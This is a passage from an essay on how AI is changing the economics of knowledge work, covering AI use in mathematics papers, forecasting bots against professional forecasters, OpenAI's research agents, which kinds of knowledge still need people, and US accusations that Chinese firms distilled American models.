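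AI has spread through ordinary mathematical work too. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half by late November. Part of the rise may be better disclosure. De Bie's *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) examined all 152 papers from two fields in one week of September. Of these, 53 (35%) reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and 85 had no statement about AI. The true share could therefore have been anywhere from 35% to 91%.

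Most research mathematicians earn a university salary, so they lose no sales when AI proves a theorem, but AI proofs could still affect whom universities hire. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving authors no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They would get credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, creating a concept or taking responsibility for the result. This amounts to judging mathematicians by their marginal value over AI. A student who spends a year on a lemma that a model can prove in an hour would get no credit for it, and at the start of a three-year project she can't know which parts will still count at the end. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) argue that early-career researchers have the most at stake. The medallists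 note that supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills, and Guo's rule would give no credit for developing them.

### Forecasting

Forecasters also work largely from public material. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

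| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) calculates in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as this summer's would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The best people still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the previous season. Bots also vary widely in quality, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

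In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't. He works with a company that makes forecasting AI. Suppose a panel of professionals charges $5,000 for a forecast and a team of bots costs $50 to run. A client should hire the panel only if its extra accuracy is worth at least $4,950, which would be rare judging by this summer's results.

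The owner of a good forecasting system can also bet on its forecasts instead of selling them to clients. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Profits like these should shrink as more bots trade on similar forecasts, just as returns on stock predictors fell after publication.

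Forecasting bots still need new facts. Cheap forecasting could make the analyst's figure more valuable to society, because thousands of forecasts might use it instead of ten, but she earns more only if she can charge for those uses.

### Research at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated researcher. For now, people set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

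In November the company published estimates of how often its agents finish a task without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that better agents may not explain the whole rise, because its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. The rate also varies by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models for users.

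These rates leave plenty for people to do. If a project needs five tasks in a row and agents have an independent 46% chance of finishing each one alone, they will finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time. But a person may need only a few minutes to correct an agent. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks on which agents worked for four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. One researcher could supervise several such agents, which would let the company do the same amount of work with fewer researchers. Given a hypothetical choice, the median OpenAI researcher would rather lose 40% of the team's staff than its best coding agents.

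### What it takes to produce knowledge

AI has advanced fastest where everything needed for a new result is already on a computer. Other kinds of knowledge require someone to gather new information first.

| What production requires | Example | What could replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from public material | A proof, a forecast, a review of published studies | AI already does much of this |
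| First-hand observation | Asking forty companies about delays | Agents that make the calls, or sensors that report automatically |
| A physical experiment | Testing a new insulating oil | Automated laboratories |
| Access to people or private records | A hospital's patient files | The owner's own AI system |
| A statement of what someone wants | A patient's choice of treatment | A prediction, where the buyer will accept one |
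| Accountable testimony | An engineer's signature on a safety report | A company that accepts liability for its AI |

Some academic scientists already ask AI to help them choose what to study. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and university researchers, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. The scientists usually supplied the specific research question themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it, but when they were still looking for a direction, they often asked what to investigate. They had all enrolled in a special plan for researchers, so they may be keener on AI than most scientists.

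Observation will always be necessary, but it may not always require a person. If an AI agent could call forty companies at $5 a call, the answers would cost $200, compared with $60,000 for the analyst's report. However, the sales managers might hang up, or give the agent only the official delivery date and not the real one. And if three hundred utilities each had an agent call every week, a manufacturer would probably stop answering or publish the information itself. The analyst could lose her advantage within a few years on facts that sources would tell any caller, but she will probably keep it longer on what they tell only people they trust.

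Experiments are slower to automate because equipment is expensive and cells grow at their own pace. Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged a language model. But if a study takes 24 months, eight of them spent on reading, analysis and writing, it would still take 16 months even if AI did that part instantly. The laboratory could then complete 50% more studies in the same time, and might hire more people to run them. Robots could eventually do the physical work too, and the income would then go to whoever owned the laboratory.

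Keeping records private protects the hospital that owns the files more than the researcher who used to analyse them, because the hospital can now run its own AI system on the same data. A reporter with confidential sources is in a stronger position than the researcher, because her sources trust her personally and she can take that trust to another employer.

Even a perfectly accurate prediction cannot replace a vote or a patient's consent, because each counts only if the person gives it. A company testing a new yogurt flavour may settle for simulated customers. People also earn very little for stating a preference, since everyone can do it. A pollster might give 1,000 people $5 each and sell the results for many times the total. The Associated Press's sale of election-night polling data to Anthropic suggests that AI companies will pay for such results, but they pay the organisation that collects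 the answers.

Accountability could last longest, because it depends on rules and not on what models can do. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes research, requires every author to be an identifiable human who answers for the contents, according to a policy quoted in *Quick clarification on authorship*. But signing a report takes much less time than writing it, which weakens this protection. Suppose an engineer used to spend 100 hours writing a safety report at $200 an hour, and now spends two hours checking one that AI wrote. Her fee falls from $20,000 to $400, and she needs 50 times as many reports to fill the same working year.

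### When AI companies are copied

AI companies have the analyst's problem too. To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers reveal some of what the stronger model's maker paid for, including skills bought from experts. The maker can keep an expert's marking criteria private, but it can't sell the resulting model without showing customers what good answers look like.

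In a joint advisory in September 2026, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly got around restrictions on Chinese users by using resellers known as "transfer stations", sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switching to another route whenever an American company blocked them.

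A company could save a lot of money by training its model on another model's answers. At $50 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000, about a thousandth of what OpenAI spent in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released. The company would still have to pretrain its own model and buy computers to run it, so it would avoid only part of the total cost.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States. The American agencies agree that the technique is legitimate in itself, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the companies' terms of use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a longer extract of the same story, says a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and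 other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

American AI companies have themselves trained on other people's writing without permission, which they defend as fair use. They can point out that their customers accept terms of use before getting any answers, which gives them a stronger contractual claim than a newspaper that lets anyone read its website. But as the analyst found with her subscribers, a contract is of limited use once the material has been passed on to other people.

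The leading companies have so far coped with copying by staying ahead. The best open models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune. At that rate, a company with a six-month lead would bring in about $34 billion before open models caught up. Only part of that revenue would come from the lead, because some customers would stay even if a free model were just as good. Maintaining the lead is also very expensive, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter.

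A company can lengthen its lead by using a model internally before selling access, because outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. It can also give discoveries away to advertise the model that made them. For example, anyone may read and build on OpenAI's proofs, but OpenAI charges for the system that found them. Boldrin and Levine recommended a similar strategy to musicians and programmers.

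### Lead time for one person

A rival can copy the analyst's finding by reading one sentence, whereas copying a model takes millions of requests and a lot of computing. An AI company also already has millions of customers on the day it releases a model. With one day of lead time and $2,000 in sales, the analyst would need 30 times as many buyers that same morning to cover her $60,000.

She can't match the company's spending on research either. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, a rate that would use up the analyst's whole budget in 25 days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, which would use it up in less than three. The company would usually draw conclusions from public data before she could.

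However, her market of three hundred utilities and manufacturers may be too small for a company that earns $185 million a day to build a dedicated product for, though a small rival with the same AI tools might want it. She can also use AI for the drafting and analysis, and spend the time she saves talking to people in the industry. Her lead would then depend less on speed than on sales managers who will talk to her but not to a competitor's software. Thirty utilities paying $2,000 a year each would cover the $60,000, if they want to be able to call her before they order and don't share her answers.
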